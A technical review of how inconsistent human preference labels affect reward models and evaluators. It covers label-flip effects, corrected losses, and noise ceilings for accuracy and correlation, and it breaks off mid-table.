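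The researchers looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot responses, and in PluriHarms, 100 people scored prompts for harm from 0 to 100. The researchers used an automatic measure of similarity in meaning to find similar items that the same person had rated, and counted a gap of at least 15 points between the ratings as inconsistent. They found inconsistency in 136 of 683 PRISM pairs (19.9%) and 240 of 673 PluriHarms ratings of paired prompts (35.7%). An appendix gives a PRISM rate of 54.9% at the same similarity threshold but for 43,933 pairs, so the result depends heavily on which pairs are counted.

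A similar-prompt test can't show that a rater should have given two prompts the same score. The 673 PluriHarms ratings came from seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged that four of these pairs differed in harm. One prompt asked how a school records grades, and its partner asked what personal details the school holds. The researchers thought the second should score higher, and raters scored it 22.7 points higher on average, but the 15-point rule counts a gap that size as inconsistent. On the three pairs the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of the gaps exceeded 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

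Exact repeats are stronger evidence. In 44 PRISM cases, the same person gave scores at least 15 points apart to an identical prompt and response from the same model. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classed 25 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as preferences formed on the spot, four as signs of confusion or inattention, and one as a real but unsettled view. They looked only at inconsistent cases, so these counts don't show how common non-attitudes are. They also inferred raters' states of mind largely from the content, and classed all 18 cases with greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes.

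Their most striking result is about harm labels. For each rater and each theme, such as privacy, they calculated

inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / expected variance of the same number of scores drawn at random from that rater.

An inconsistency value near 1 means that a rater's scores vary as much within a theme as they do overall. Raters with below-median inconsistency rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful than the other raters did. Removing the more inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

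But this ratio doesn't use repeat ratings, and prompts on one theme can differ in how harmful they are. Suppose two raters' scores each have an overall variance of 900. One rater gives five privacy prompts 90, 95, 95, 100 and 100, for a ratio of 0.02. The other gives them 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, for a ratio of 1.1. The second rater may be answering at random or carefully separating mild requests from serious ones. Removing raters with high ratios could therefore exclude the one who makes finer distinctions and has a more permissive view of harm.

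The changed verdicts don't show which labels were right, either. In a simulation with five raters per prompt, Ghafouri and colleagues found that 17 prompts changed verdict when they kept only the less inconsistent raters, and 11 when they kept only the more inconsistent ones. Keeping a random half of the raters would also change some majority verdicts, and including that comparison would have helped isolate the effect of inconsistency. The researchers leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

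### More than one acceptable response

A rater may also have to choose between two responses they find acceptable. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hidden Consensus* that picking a single winner then hides valid alternatives. One of their examples is the date of Malaysia's independence, which can be given as 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

Twenty Malaysians marked each of three responses to a prompt as acceptable or not, with three people judging each of 107 prompts. In 85 prompts (79%), at least two responses were each accepted by two or more people. If researchers kept only the most accepted response to each prompt, they would keep the first response 57 times, the second 36 times and the third 14 times. Yet a majority accepted the first response in 79 prompts, the second in 80 and the third in 73. In 44 prompts, responses tied for most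 accepted, so the first response's apparent lead may partly reflect how the researchers broke ties.

The 79% figure doesn't show whether participants accepted responses thoughtfully or indiscriminately. They marked 65% of all responses acceptable. If they had marked that share at random, at least two responses would still have won majority support in about 80% of prompts, and at least two would have won unanimous support in 18%, close to the observed 21.5%.

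The participants' written reasons are better evidence. For a question about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three participants accepted a response with practical advice. Two also accepted a response that weighed moral principle against career obligations, and gave coherent reasons. Choosing only the first response would treat the second the same as one that everyone rejected.

A reward model can give two good responses nearly equal scores, so it doesn't have to discard the second. But forced-choice labels record only which response the rater preferred, not whether the other was unacceptable or nearly as good. Asking raters separately whether each response is acceptable would preserve that difference.

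### Averaging, filtering or modelling disagreement

Each explanation supports a different use of the labels.

| If disagreement comes mainly from | Averaging | Filtering | Modelling disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occasion error around a shared view | Recovers that view | Helps if it removes careless answers | Mistakes uncertainty for diversity |
| Stable differences of opinion | Estimates the average opinion but hides the split | Can remove a minority's view | Can predict who or how many will prefer each response |
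| No underlying preference | Gives a precise-looking average of arbitrary answers | Removes labels with little information | Fits patterns that won't recur |
| Several acceptable responses | Gives similar scores if there are enough labels | Can remove useful examples of equal quality | Can keep all the acceptable responses |

Researchers could distinguish random error from real differences of opinion by having several people judge the same pairs twice, some weeks apart, with the responses in a new order. Suppose 60% of the labels for a pair favour response A. If every rater leans slightly towards A and chooses it 60% of the time, each will repeat their choice only 52% of the time. If instead 60% of raters firmly prefer A and 40% firmly prefer B, nearly all will repeat their choices. Two different raters would agree 52% of the time in either case, so researchers need the repeated judgments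 to tell the cases apart.

Each of the preference studies above has half of this design. MultiPref has four raters per pair but one judgment from each, while the memory study has repeats, but its participants judged responses to their own queries. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between. If several raters also judged those items, the same data could measure both differences in taste and occasion error.

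Chew and colleagues offer another test, in which raters explain their labels and judge one another's. If a few items account for most of the rejections, the raters are probably struggling with the same difficult cases. If certain pairs of raters regularly accept each other's labels and reject other people's, the raters probably hold different standards.

Raters can answer consistently without expressing a sound preference. A rater who always trusts a convincing but broken link will repeat the same mistake, and two raters can each consistently apply a different meaning of "helpful". Researchers could ask raters for their reasons, correct any factual mistakes and let them choose again. If a rater's choice changes, the first one was probably an error, but if it stays the same, it is better evidence of a real difference of opinion.

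## What noisy labels do to an evaluator in training

How much harm wrong labels do to a reward model depends on their number, but even more on whether they follow a pattern.

### How a reward model learns from choices

In the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a rater chooses response 1 depends only on the reward gap, d = r₁ − r₂:

P = σ(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)).

Equivalently, the gap equals the *log-odds* of the choice, log(P / (1 − P)). A gap of 0 means an even split, and a gap of 2.20 means 90% of raters choose response 1.

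*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives a set of assumptions that lead to this formula. Each response has a fixed true value. A rater adds a personal bias to each value and picks the response with the larger total. The difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution, which resembles a bell curve, with the same spread for every pair. The formula therefore allows raters to differ but treats all pairs with the same gap in true value as equally easy to judge.

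Training adjusts the rewards to minimise the average of

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

Suppose 90% of raters prefer one response and the model's score gap is already 2.20, which gives that response a probability of 0.9. A label for the preferred response has a loss of 0.11, and a label for the other response has a loss of 2.30. Each label pushes the gap towards the response it favours, in proportion to one minus the probability the model gave that response. The push is therefore proportional to 0.1 for the preferred response and 0.9 for the other. Nine labels for the preferred response balance one for the other, so the gap stays at 2.20.

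Most responses appear in only one comparison, so the model has to generalise from similar texts. Random errors in the labels can cancel out only across those texts.

### Random flips

Suppose that raters click the wrong button at random in a fraction e of cases. The record shows response 1 as the winner if a rater preferred it and clicked correctly, or preferred the other response and slipped:

P′ = (1 − e)P + e(1 − P) = (1 − 2e)P + e.

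With P = 0.9 and e = 0.2, P′ is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.2 = 0.74. The log-odds fall from 2.20 to 1.05, so even with unlimited data the model would learn less than half of the true gap.

Subtracting one half from both sides gives P′ − ½ = (1 − 2e)(P − ½). As long as e is below one half, the response that most raters prefer still gets most of the labels. If e is exactly one half, the labels carry no information, and if e is higher, the other response gets most of the labels.

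The table shows the effect of 20% flips on pairs with different gaps.

| Raters who prefer response 1 | Labels for response 1 | True gap | Gap in the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 53% | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 90% | 74% | 2.20 | 1.05 |
| 99% | 79% | 4.60 | 1.35 |
| 100% | 80% | Unlimited | 1.39 |

This shrinkage does little harm if developers use the reward model only to pick the best of several responses, because that choice, as Sun and colleagues point out, depends only on the order of the rewards. The shrinkage matters more in reinforcement learning, where developers usually subtract a penalty when the language model drifts too far from its starting point. Halving every reward has the same effect as doubling that penalty.

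Because large reward gaps shrink more than small ones, the gaps also stop adding up. If A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, the gap between A and C should be 4.39. After 20% of the labels are flipped, they imply a gap of 1.05 between A and B, 1.05 between B and C, and 1.34 between A and C. No three rewards fit these gaps exactly, so training produces rewards that only approximate them. If raters compare all the pairs equally often, these rewards still rank A, B and C correctly.

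Flipped labels also raise the amount of data needed. For close pairs, if a fraction e of the labels are flipped, finding the preferred response takes about 1 / (1 − 2e)² times as many labels. That is 2.8 times as many at 20% flips, 6.3 times at 30% and 25 times at 40%.

### Experiments with added noise

Researchers have tested these predictions by adding errors to training labels. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) swapped chosen and rejected responses in public datasets. Sun and colleagues used reward models as simulated annotators, as did *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026).

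| Study | Reward models trained | Labels | Errors | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Four, with 350 million to 7 billion parameters | Four public datasets | 30%, at random | Models kept 79–95% of their peak accuracy |
| Sun and colleagues | Small models using text representations from six language models | 40,000 simulated choices | 5–38%, more on close pairs | The responses they selected got worse as errors rose |
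| Aouad and colleagues | 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters | Up to 300,000 simulated choices | 33.6%, more on close pairs | Quality still grew with more data, but less regularly |

The first result looks better than it is, because guessing already gives 50% accuracy. If a model's peak accuracy is 70%, keeping 90% of it means falling to 63%, which loses about a third of its lead over guessing. The worst case was Llama2-7B on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. It kept 78.9% of its peak, which would be about 55% accuracy if the peak were 70%. The chat version kept 92.7%, but its developers had already trained it on part of HH-RLHF.

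Shen and colleagues report that accuracy held up until they had flipped 30–40% of labels. The original labels contained errors, so the true error rate was higher. If 20% were wrong to begin with, flipping 30% of all labels at random would make 38% wrong.

As the derivation predicts, label flips also moved the models' predicted probabilities towards 0.5. On UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by a language model, the calibration error (the gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies) fell from 0.183 to 0.086. The models had been overconfident, and the flips happened to offset this without adding any information.

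Sun and colleagues compared Bradley–Terry training with a simple classifier that predicts from each response alone whether it won its comparison. Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than about 10% of labels were wrong, and the classifier was more robust above that rate. Their simulated annotator picked the better response with probability σ(β × gap), which is the Bradley–Terry formula with every reward multiplied by β. Because this noise fitted the Bradley–Terry model's assumptions, the model's weakness at high error rates probably came from limited data or the training procedure.

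More data can compensate for random errors, but with diminishing returns. Aouad and colleagues found that the best achievable gain in response quality grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Under that rule, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons adds half as much as going from 600 to 30,000. The rule explained 99% of the variation for the smallest model with clean labels and 95% with noisy ones.

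All three studies used kinds of noise that do relatively little harm in training. The errors were either equally likely on every pair or rarest on pairs where one response was clearly better.

### Noise that depends on what raters notice

Real raters can be wrong most of the time about a particular kind of pair. Suppose one response contains a convincing but broken link and the other gives a plainer, correct answer. Only 30% of raters click the link, and 90% of them prefer the plain answer. Of the raters who don't click, 20% prefer it. The plain answer therefore gets 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 41%, of the labels, and the response with the broken link wins. Collecting more labels like these would make a reward model more confident in the wrong choice.

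Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, describes such cases with a formula for the log-odds of a choice:

log-odds = η + βΔ.

Δ is the difference in quality that a rater would see after careful thought, β measures how much attention the rater gives to that difference, and η is a default leaning, such as a preference for a familiar format. Raters may split evenly because the responses are equally good ("hard because close", in Xing's terms) or because the difference is difficult to spot ("hard because hidden"). Both cases produce the same labels, and a Bradley–Terry model treats both as a small gap in quality.

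If attention is the same for every pair and raters have no default leaning, all rewards shrink by the same factor and stay in the same order. If attention varies, the order can change even when most raters are right about every pair. In one of Xing's examples, the true values are 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. The table uses one of the noise levels for which the result holds.

| Pair | True gap | Attention (β) | Log-odds | Raters who choose the better response |
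|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| B and C | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 88% |

With 100 comparisons of each pair, A wins about 120 times, B 128 times and C 52 times. When all pairs appear equally often, Bradley–Terry ranks responses by total wins, so it puts B ahead of A. This happens because raters see B's advantage over C more easily than A's advantages over B and C.

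A set of rewards can fit the choices exactly only if the log-odds sum to zero around the cycle from A to B, B to C and C back to A, because the reward gaps add each reward once and subtract it once. Here the log-odds sum to 0.4 + 2.0 − 0.4 = 2.0, so no single reward per response can reproduce them.

Low attention also makes labels less informative. The number of labels needed to find out which response is better is proportional to 1/(β²Δ²), so halving attention quadruples it. If raters don't notice the difference at all, no number is enough. No one can recover Δ from the choices alone, because a small difference that raters see clearly can give the same log-odds as a large one they barely notice.

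Xing looked for cycles in 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes on 74 pairs of chatbots. Cycles made up 4.2% of the variation in log-odds, against the 2.5% expected from sampling noise alone (p = 0.008), so a single score per chatbot fits these votes well but not perfectly. Pooling different prompts and voters can also create cycles, as can random flips (shown in the A, B and C example with 20% flips), so the result doesn't show that attention is the cause.

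### What published noise rates measure

Researchers sometimes publish a single noise rate for a whole dataset. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates this rate with Cleanlab, a software library that compares each label with a classifier's prediction and flags labels that look doubtful. The noise rate is the share of labels flagged, which was 38.97% for HH-RLHF (125,334 of 321,600), 47.77% for SHP (preferences between Reddit comments) and 3.58% for HelpSteer (scores of single responses).

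A flag means the classifier and the label disagree, and either may be wrong. A weak classifier will flag many correct labels. Pan and colleagues give few details about the classifier they used, but their own method scores each response separately. If the classifier did the same, HH-RLHF would have been hard to classify, because an average response can be preferred or rejected depending on the response it is compared with. HelpSteer's scores describe one response at a time, which could explain part of the difference between the datasets.

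*How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao et al., 2024) also suggests that 38.97% is too high to be a rate of random flips. The study compared HH-RLHF labels with the choices of eight high-scoring reward models. At least four of the models agreed with the label in 74% of pairs, counting pairs on which the models split four to four. If 39% of labels were flips, even a perfect judge would match only 61% of them.

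In the same comparison, none of the eight models agreed with the label on 7.11% of pairs, and one to three agreed on another 18.66%. Yeh and colleagues then asked three people to relabel 40 pairs from each level of agreement and explain their answers. The annotators could also call both responses good or both bad.

The researchers examined the pairs where every model and most of the new annotators disagreed with the original label. They judged 64% of these original labels to be clear mistakes. In one, a user asked for date ideas other than board games, and the original rater chose the response that suggested board games again. The remaining 36% involved matters of taste, different standards or two bad responses. Among pairs that divided the new annotators, the researchers attributed only 2% to mislabelling.

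Therefore, even when all eight models and a human majority disagree with a label, it isn't necessarily a mistake. The models' judgments also aren't independent, because reward models often learn from the same datasets and can share a bias. The sample was small, but if the 64% applied to every pair whose label no model agreed with, clear mistakes in that group would make up about 4.6% of the dataset. Other groups contain mistakes too, so 4.6% is not an estimate of the total.

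### Changing the loss

Some remedies keep all the labels but change how strongly the model reacts to them. *Label smoothing* treats each label as if it had a probability e of being wrong. If ℓ(d) is the usual loss for a gap d in favour of the chosen response, the smoothed loss is

(1 − e)ℓ(d) + eℓ(−d) = ℓ(d) + ed.

The extra term penalises large gaps. For a pair with one label, the ordinary loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so a flexible model can memorise a wrong label with high confidence. With e = 0.2, the smoothed loss is lowest at a gap of 1.39.

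Smoothing limits overconfidence, but it doesn't undo the shrinkage that flips cause. In the example where flips reduce a 90% preference to 74%, smoothing reduces it further, to 64%. The *unbiased corrected loss* works in the opposite direction:

[(1 − e)ℓ(d) − eℓ(−d)] / (1 − 2e) = ℓ(d) − ed / (1 − 2e).

Averaged over random flips, this equals the loss on clean labels. In the example it restores the original 90%.

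The correction assumes that e is known and is the same for every pair. Suppose the true flip rate is 10% but a developer assumes 20%. A 90% preference then appears as 82% in the labels, and the correction turns that into 103%, which is impossible, so the gap grows without limit. The same can happen with a single label even when e is right, so developers need another way to limit the gaps, such as stopping training early. Using the 38.97% for HH-RLHF as a flip rate would make these problems worse.

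*Margins* use information about how strong each preference is. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, describe the standard form:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m).

With a margin of m in the loss, the model has to score the chosen response m further ahead of the rejected one to reach the same loss. If 74% of labels favour one response and every label has a margin of 1, the learned reward gap rises from 1.05 to about 1.7. This happens whether the other 26% are mistakes or real differences of opinion, so a margin can also produce a large reward gap when raters are divided.

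Developers often calculate margins from the difference between two ratings, so each margin contains the errors in both. Chittepu and colleagues instead ask an annotator which of two preferences is stronger, then use the model's gap for the weaker preference as the margin for the stronger one. They tested this method with direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

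The tests used scores or judgments from language models, so they don't show how well people would answer such questions. However, the results point to a problem with judging training methods by accuracy. One way of selecting comparisons improved accuracy by about 8 percentage points over the best existing method, but another produced better text. Accuracy counts a weak preference as much as a strong one, so a model can gain accuracy on close pairs while getting worse at judging the large differences, which matter most.

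### Dropping and correcting labels

Other remedies try to find the bad labels. Pan and colleagues' SelectiveRM uses *optimal transport*, a mathematical way to match two sets of items with the least total mismatch. It matches recorded labels with the reward model's predictions, and the mismatch is greater if the texts are less alike or if the label and the prediction disagree. The method leaves the worst-matching part of the data unmatched and drops those labels from that training step.

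The researchers flipped 20% of the training labels in three datasets and measured the squared error on unaltered test labels. Lower is better.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.083 | 0.120 | 0.089 |
| Loss correction with estimated flip rates | 0.080 | 0.117 | 0.083 |
| Negative label smoothing | 0.073 | 0.111 | 0.074 |
| Best earlier method (ILDE) | 0.066 | 0.108 | 0.062 |
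| SelectiveRM | 0.063 | 0.107 | 0.057 |

SelectiveRM did best, but an earlier method achieved most of the improvement. Negative smoothing changes the loss in the same direction as the unbiased correction, and it beat the version of that correction that used estimated flip rates.

SelectiveRM assumes that similar texts deserve similar labels and that wrong labels differ from those of similar texts. If most raters trust broken links, the label from a rater who checked them will look like an error. Labels from a minority with a different but reasonable preference will too. The method also requires choosing what share of labels to leave out, which Pan and colleagues set with the Cleanlab estimate. On HH-RLHF, that would mean leaving out 39% of the labels.

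People can check doubtful labels instead. *Skywork-Reward-V2* collected 40 million existing preference pairs (SynPref-40M) and used people and language models to clean them. In each of eight rounds, people verified some pairs, and language models labelled others using similar verified examples. The paper then trained a reward model and looked for new pairs like those the model got wrong. After about a million pairs, it processed the rest automatically, keeping labels that agreed with the trained reward models and sending many of the others to language models. This left 26 million pairs.

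In an earlier version of the dataset, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve the starting model. In a one-round test, filtering by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human curation raised it by 2.3.

A separate test shows that having a person in the process is not enough:

| What the human annotators had | Average score |
|---|---|
| No new annotation (starting model) | 71.0 |
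| Only the conversation and two responses | 71.4 |
| Also notes on the task and what a good answer needs | 72.1 |
| Also a strict protocol, search engines and other tools | 74.2 |

The annotators labelled a different set of pairs in each condition, and models trained on the original labels of those sets differed by up to 0.6 points. The gain from unaided judgment could therefore be chance, but the gain from the full protocol is too large to be chance. These results fit Xing's argument that labels improve when raters can see differences they would otherwise miss, although the experiment didn't measure attention.

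The developers also reversed labels from the discarded pool and added them to the training data. Their best model's average score rose from 85.8 to 88.6. If the discarded labels had been random, reversing them would have made no difference, so many were probably wrong by the standards of the benchmarks.

### Translation metrics: many crowd scores, few expert ones

Learned translation metrics often train on numerical scores, where random error has a milder effect. If a model gives a translation the score s, and raters' scores y vary around their average, the expected squared error is

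E[(s − y)²] = (s − E[y])² + Var(y).

The variance doesn't depend on the evaluator's prediction s, so the best prediction is still the average score. Random error makes that average harder to learn but doesn't shrink the differences between translations, whereas careless raters do. If 20% of scores are unrelated to the translation and average 60, translations worth 80 and 40 will average 76 and 44.

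Errors that raters share are harder to deal with, because averaging doesn't remove them. In the study by Freitag and colleagues, for example, WMT's raters gave low scores to the freely worded human translation. Suppose crowd raters score such translations 10 points too low, and a single score has a random error of 25 points. Averaging seven ratings reduces the random error to about 9 points, which is already less than the bias. Averaging 100 ratings reduces it to 2.5 points, but the bias is still 10.

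This is the case for training a metric in two stages. It can first learn from plentiful direct assessment scores to recognise fluent sentences, missing content and other broad differences in quality. Training on the much scarcer MQM scores can then correct what the crowd got wrong. MetricX-25 is trained this way. Juraska and colleagues kept older ratings in the second stage, which may help the metric retain what it learned about languages and kinds of text for which few expert scores exist.

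Sai and colleagues got a small gain from training COMET further on expert scores, which gives some idea of what the second stage adds. Better labels may not explain all of the gain, because the new data also introduced new languages. The comparison also didn't include a metric trained only on expert scores, which would show how much the earlier ratings contributed.

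## The highest score an evaluator can reach on noisy labels

Gold labels contain the same kinds of error as training labels, so even a perfect evaluator will seem to make mistakes when tested against them. The *noise ceiling* is the accuracy or correlation that a perfect evaluator would reach against a given set of labels. An accuracy of 75% is mediocre if the ceiling is 95%, but nearly the best possible if it is 76%.

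### Accuracy against single labels

Suppose that one response in each pair is better, that a gold label names it with probability q, and that an evaluator picks it with probability a. If their errors are unrelated, the evaluator matches the label when both are right or both are wrong:

score = aq + (1 − a)(1 − q).

A perfect evaluator has a = 1 and scores q, so q is the ceiling. If q is 0.8, a perfect evaluator scores 80%, one that is right 90% of the time scores 74%, and one that is right 70% of the time scores 62%. The real gap of 20 points between the last two shrinks to 12, because label noise multiplies every gap by 2q − 1. Anyone who knows q can reverse the calculation:

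a = (score − (1 − q)) / (2q − 1).

A score of 74% then becomes (0.74 − 0.20) / 0.6, or 90%.

In this formula, an evaluator that does better than guessing never scores above its true accuracy. Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, prove a more general version for any number of options, provided that when a label is wrong, the evaluator picks the right answer at least as often as any particular wrong one. An evaluator that has learned the raters' own mistakes can break this condition. In the earlier example of the convincing but broken link, raters chose the better answer in only 41% of labels. An evaluator that always chose the better answer would score 41% on such pairs, while one that shared the raters' mistake would score 59%.

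Preference data rarely include an independent record of which response is better, so in the calculations below, the "right" response is the one most raters would choose. A perfect evaluator always picks that response.

Researchers can't observe q directly, but they can estimate it from how often raters agree. Two raters who are each right with probability q, independently of each other, agree at a rate of

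A = q² + (1 − q)², which gives q = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2.

If raters agree on 73% of pairs, q is 0.84. A perfect evaluator would therefore match a rater's label 84% of the time. A second rater matches it only 73% of the time because they also make mistakes.

With more than two options, two raters who are both wrong can still disagree, so this formula no longer holds. Xu and colleagues show that the raters' average accuracy is at most about √A, as long as one rater being right doesn't make another less likely to be right. For A = 0.73 this limit is 0.85, slightly looser than the two-option figure because it ignores agreement on wrong answers.

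### When some pairs are harder than others

The calculation so far assumes that every pair is equally difficult, but raters may be nearly unanimous about one pair and evenly divided about another. For each pair, let p be the share of all potential raters who prefer the more popular response, and let m = 2p − 1 be that response's lead. An 84–16 split gives a lead of 0.68.

Two randomly chosen raters agree on the pair with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals (1 + m²)/2. A perfect evaluator matches one rater's label with probability p, which equals (1 + m)/2. Averaging over all pairs gives

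A = (1 + mean of m²) / 2
ceiling = (1 + mean of m) / 2.

The agreement rate thus reveals the mean of m², which is 2A − 1, but the ceiling depends on the mean of m. Because m lies between 0 and 1, m² is never larger than m. The mean of m is therefore at least 2A − 1, and the ceiling is at least A. The square of a mean is also never larger than the mean of the squares, so the mean of m is at most √(2A − 1). Together, these facts give

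A ≤ ceiling ≤ (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2.

With an agreement rate of 73%, the highest score an evaluator can reach is therefore between 73% and 84%. The table shows the pattern of disagreement that produces each end of the range.

| How raters divide | Agreement rate | Ceiling against one label | Ceiling against a majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous on 46% of pairs, evenly split on 54% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
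| 84–16 on every pair | 73% | 84% | 93% |

In the first pattern, no evaluator can predict the evenly split pairs, and collecting more votes doesn't help because the majority is still decided by chance. In the second, each label has a modest chance of being wrong, and a majority vote removes many of the errors. Both results assume that raters judge independently and are interchangeable, so that any of them could have judged any pair.

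The agreement rate is the ceiling only for the first pattern, though researchers often treat it as the ceiling in general. *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) tested this assumption in simulations. Two simulated annotators chose between two labels, with probabilities that depended on a single variable, and a simple statistical model learned from 1,000 of their labels. On new items, kappa was 0.16 between the two annotators and about 0.35 between the model and the annotators.

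The bounds above predict a result like this. When both labels are equally common, kappa is 2A − 1, and the highest kappa a perfect evaluator can reach lies between κ and √κ. For an annotator kappa of 0.16, that range is 0.16 to 0.40. Richie and colleagues also found that when they withheld from the model a second variable that strongly influenced the annotators, the model could agree with the annotators less than they agreed with each other.

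### Ceilings for majority votes

A majority vote is usually easier to predict than a single label, so a score against a majority shouldn't be compared with the agreement between individual raters. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people who judged which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed with each other 56% of the time, and an AI judge matched their majority 72% of the time. With 56% agreement, no evaluator could match more than 67% of single labels. The judge could score higher only because the majority vote cancelled some of the individual raters' errors.

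Zhu and colleagues published two upper limits on an evaluator's score for TASTE, their dataset of designers' preferences. Five designers judged each pair of graphics, and they voted 5–0 on 17.3% of pairs, 4–1 on 36.1% and 3–2 on 46.6%.

They put one of the ceilings, which they call "leave-one-out", at 0.741. They describe it as one designer's accuracy against the majority of the other four, but their formula calculates the share of all five designers who voted with the majority, so each designer's own vote helps decide the majority they are tested against. Five people tossing coins would score 0.69 on this measure. If the designer's own vote is left out and a 2–2 tie counts as half a match, the score is 0.60 for the published vote splits and 0.50 for coin tosses.

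The other ceiling, 0.767, assumes that the best possible evaluator matches every 5–0 and 4–1 majority and half of the 3–2 majorities. But a 4–1 vote can occur by chance when designers as a whole are evenly divided, and a 3–2 vote can reflect a real preference among designers, which a good evaluator would predict more than half the time.

The vote splits narrow down the true ceiling more than the agreement rate alone would. Two very different patterns both reproduce the published splits:

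| Underlying preferences | Best possible accuracy against the five-vote majority |
|---|---|
| Evenly divided on 53% of pairs, 79–21 on the rest | 0.70 |
| 67–33 on 96% of pairs, unanimous on the rest | 0.81 |

If designers vote independently and are interchangeable, the ceiling lies between about 0.70 and 0.81. Both published figures fall inside that range, but neither is a firm limit. Zhu and colleagues advise treating any accuracy above 0.78 as suspect and probably due to test data leaking into training, but by this calculation an evaluator might reach 0.80 without any leak.

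How their best model ranks also depends on the figure used for a single designer. The model scored 0.611, which they place 13 points below a designer. It is about level with the stricter figure of 0.60, although the designer is scored against the majority of four votes and the model against the majority of five.

### Correlation with noisy scores

For evaluators that give scores, the ceiling follows from the model in which each observed score is a true score plus random error. Error makes scores more spread out but doesn't make two sets of scores move together. It therefore leaves their covariance unchanged while increasing the standard deviations by which the correlation formula divides. The result is *attenuation*, which the psychologist Charles Spearman described in the early 1900s:

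observed r = true r × √(reliability of evaluator × reliability of human scores).

An evaluator that always gives the same score to the same output, and ranks outputs exactly by their true scores, has a reliability of 1 and a true r of 1. Its observed correlation with human scores is √(reliability of human scores), which is the highest an evaluator can reach. This ceiling is higher than the reliability of the human scores because reliability is the correlation between two noisy sets of ratings, and here only one set is noisy.

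Gold scores are often averages over several raters. If one rating has reliability ρ₁, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k ratings:

ρₖ = kρ₁ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ₁).

Suppose single ratings have a reliability of 0.3 and three people rate each output. The average rating has a reliability of 0.9/1.6, or 0.5625, so the highest correlation an evaluator can reach with it is √0.5625, or 0.75. If an evaluator's observed correlation is 0.60, its estimated correlation with the true scores is 0.60/0.75, or 0.80.

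This correction can change how results compare across conditions. In *SCRIBE* (Kolling, Moussa and colleagues, 2026), 921 people rated how strongly properties such as colour or pleasantness applied to a word, either alone or in a sentence that strengthened or weakened the association. *SCRIBE* compared these ratings with the average scores of four language models.

| Condition | Reliability of one rating | Reliability of eight | Ceiling | Observed r | Observed r / ceiling |
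|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word alone | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Sentence that weakens the association | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Sentence that strengthens it | 0.24 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.75 |

The raw correlations suggest that the models did worse on words in sentences. After correction, the correlations for the first two conditions are about the same, so noisier ratings can account for the difference between them. The third remains lower, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.67 to 0.82 and includes the other two values.

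Dividing by the ceiling matters when comparing correlations across datasets or conditions. It doesn't change the ranking of evaluators tested against the same gold scores, because all their correlations are divided by the same number.

### A perfect evaluator and a typical rater

A developer may want to know whether an evaluator could replace one human rater, which is a much easier standard to meet than perfection. A typical rater's scores contain error too, so their expected correlation with the average of k other raters is √(ρ₁ρₖ). In the example above, that is √(0.3 × 0.5625), or 0.41. An evaluator with an observed correlation of 0.60 is therefore well above a typical rater but below the 0.75 ceiling.

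| Raters in the average | Reliability of the average | Perfect evaluator | One more typical rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| 80 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.54 |

As the panel grows, the perfect evaluator's correlation with the panel's average approaches 1, but the typical rater's never rises above √0.3, or about 0.55. The rater must be from outside the panel. With a panel of three, correlating one member's ratings with an average that includes them raises the expected correlation from 0.41 to 0.73.

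*Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (Uto, 2026) applies both standards to automated essay scoring, where the usual measure is quadratic-weighted kappa. This kappa is close to the correlation when the evaluator's scores have the same mean and spread as the human scores, so similar formulas work. In one simulation with very noisy raters, the formula predicted that a perfect scorer would reach a kappa of 0.806, and it reached 0.797. The raters' kappa with each other was 0.482.

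Uto then calculated both standards for two public essay datasets, each with two ratings per essay. ASAP has eight sets of English essays, and ELLIPSE has essays by English learners, scored separately for qualities such as grammar and vocabulary. The table shows averages.

| Comparison | ASAP | ELLIPSE |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect scorer against the raters' average | 0.926 | 0.816 |
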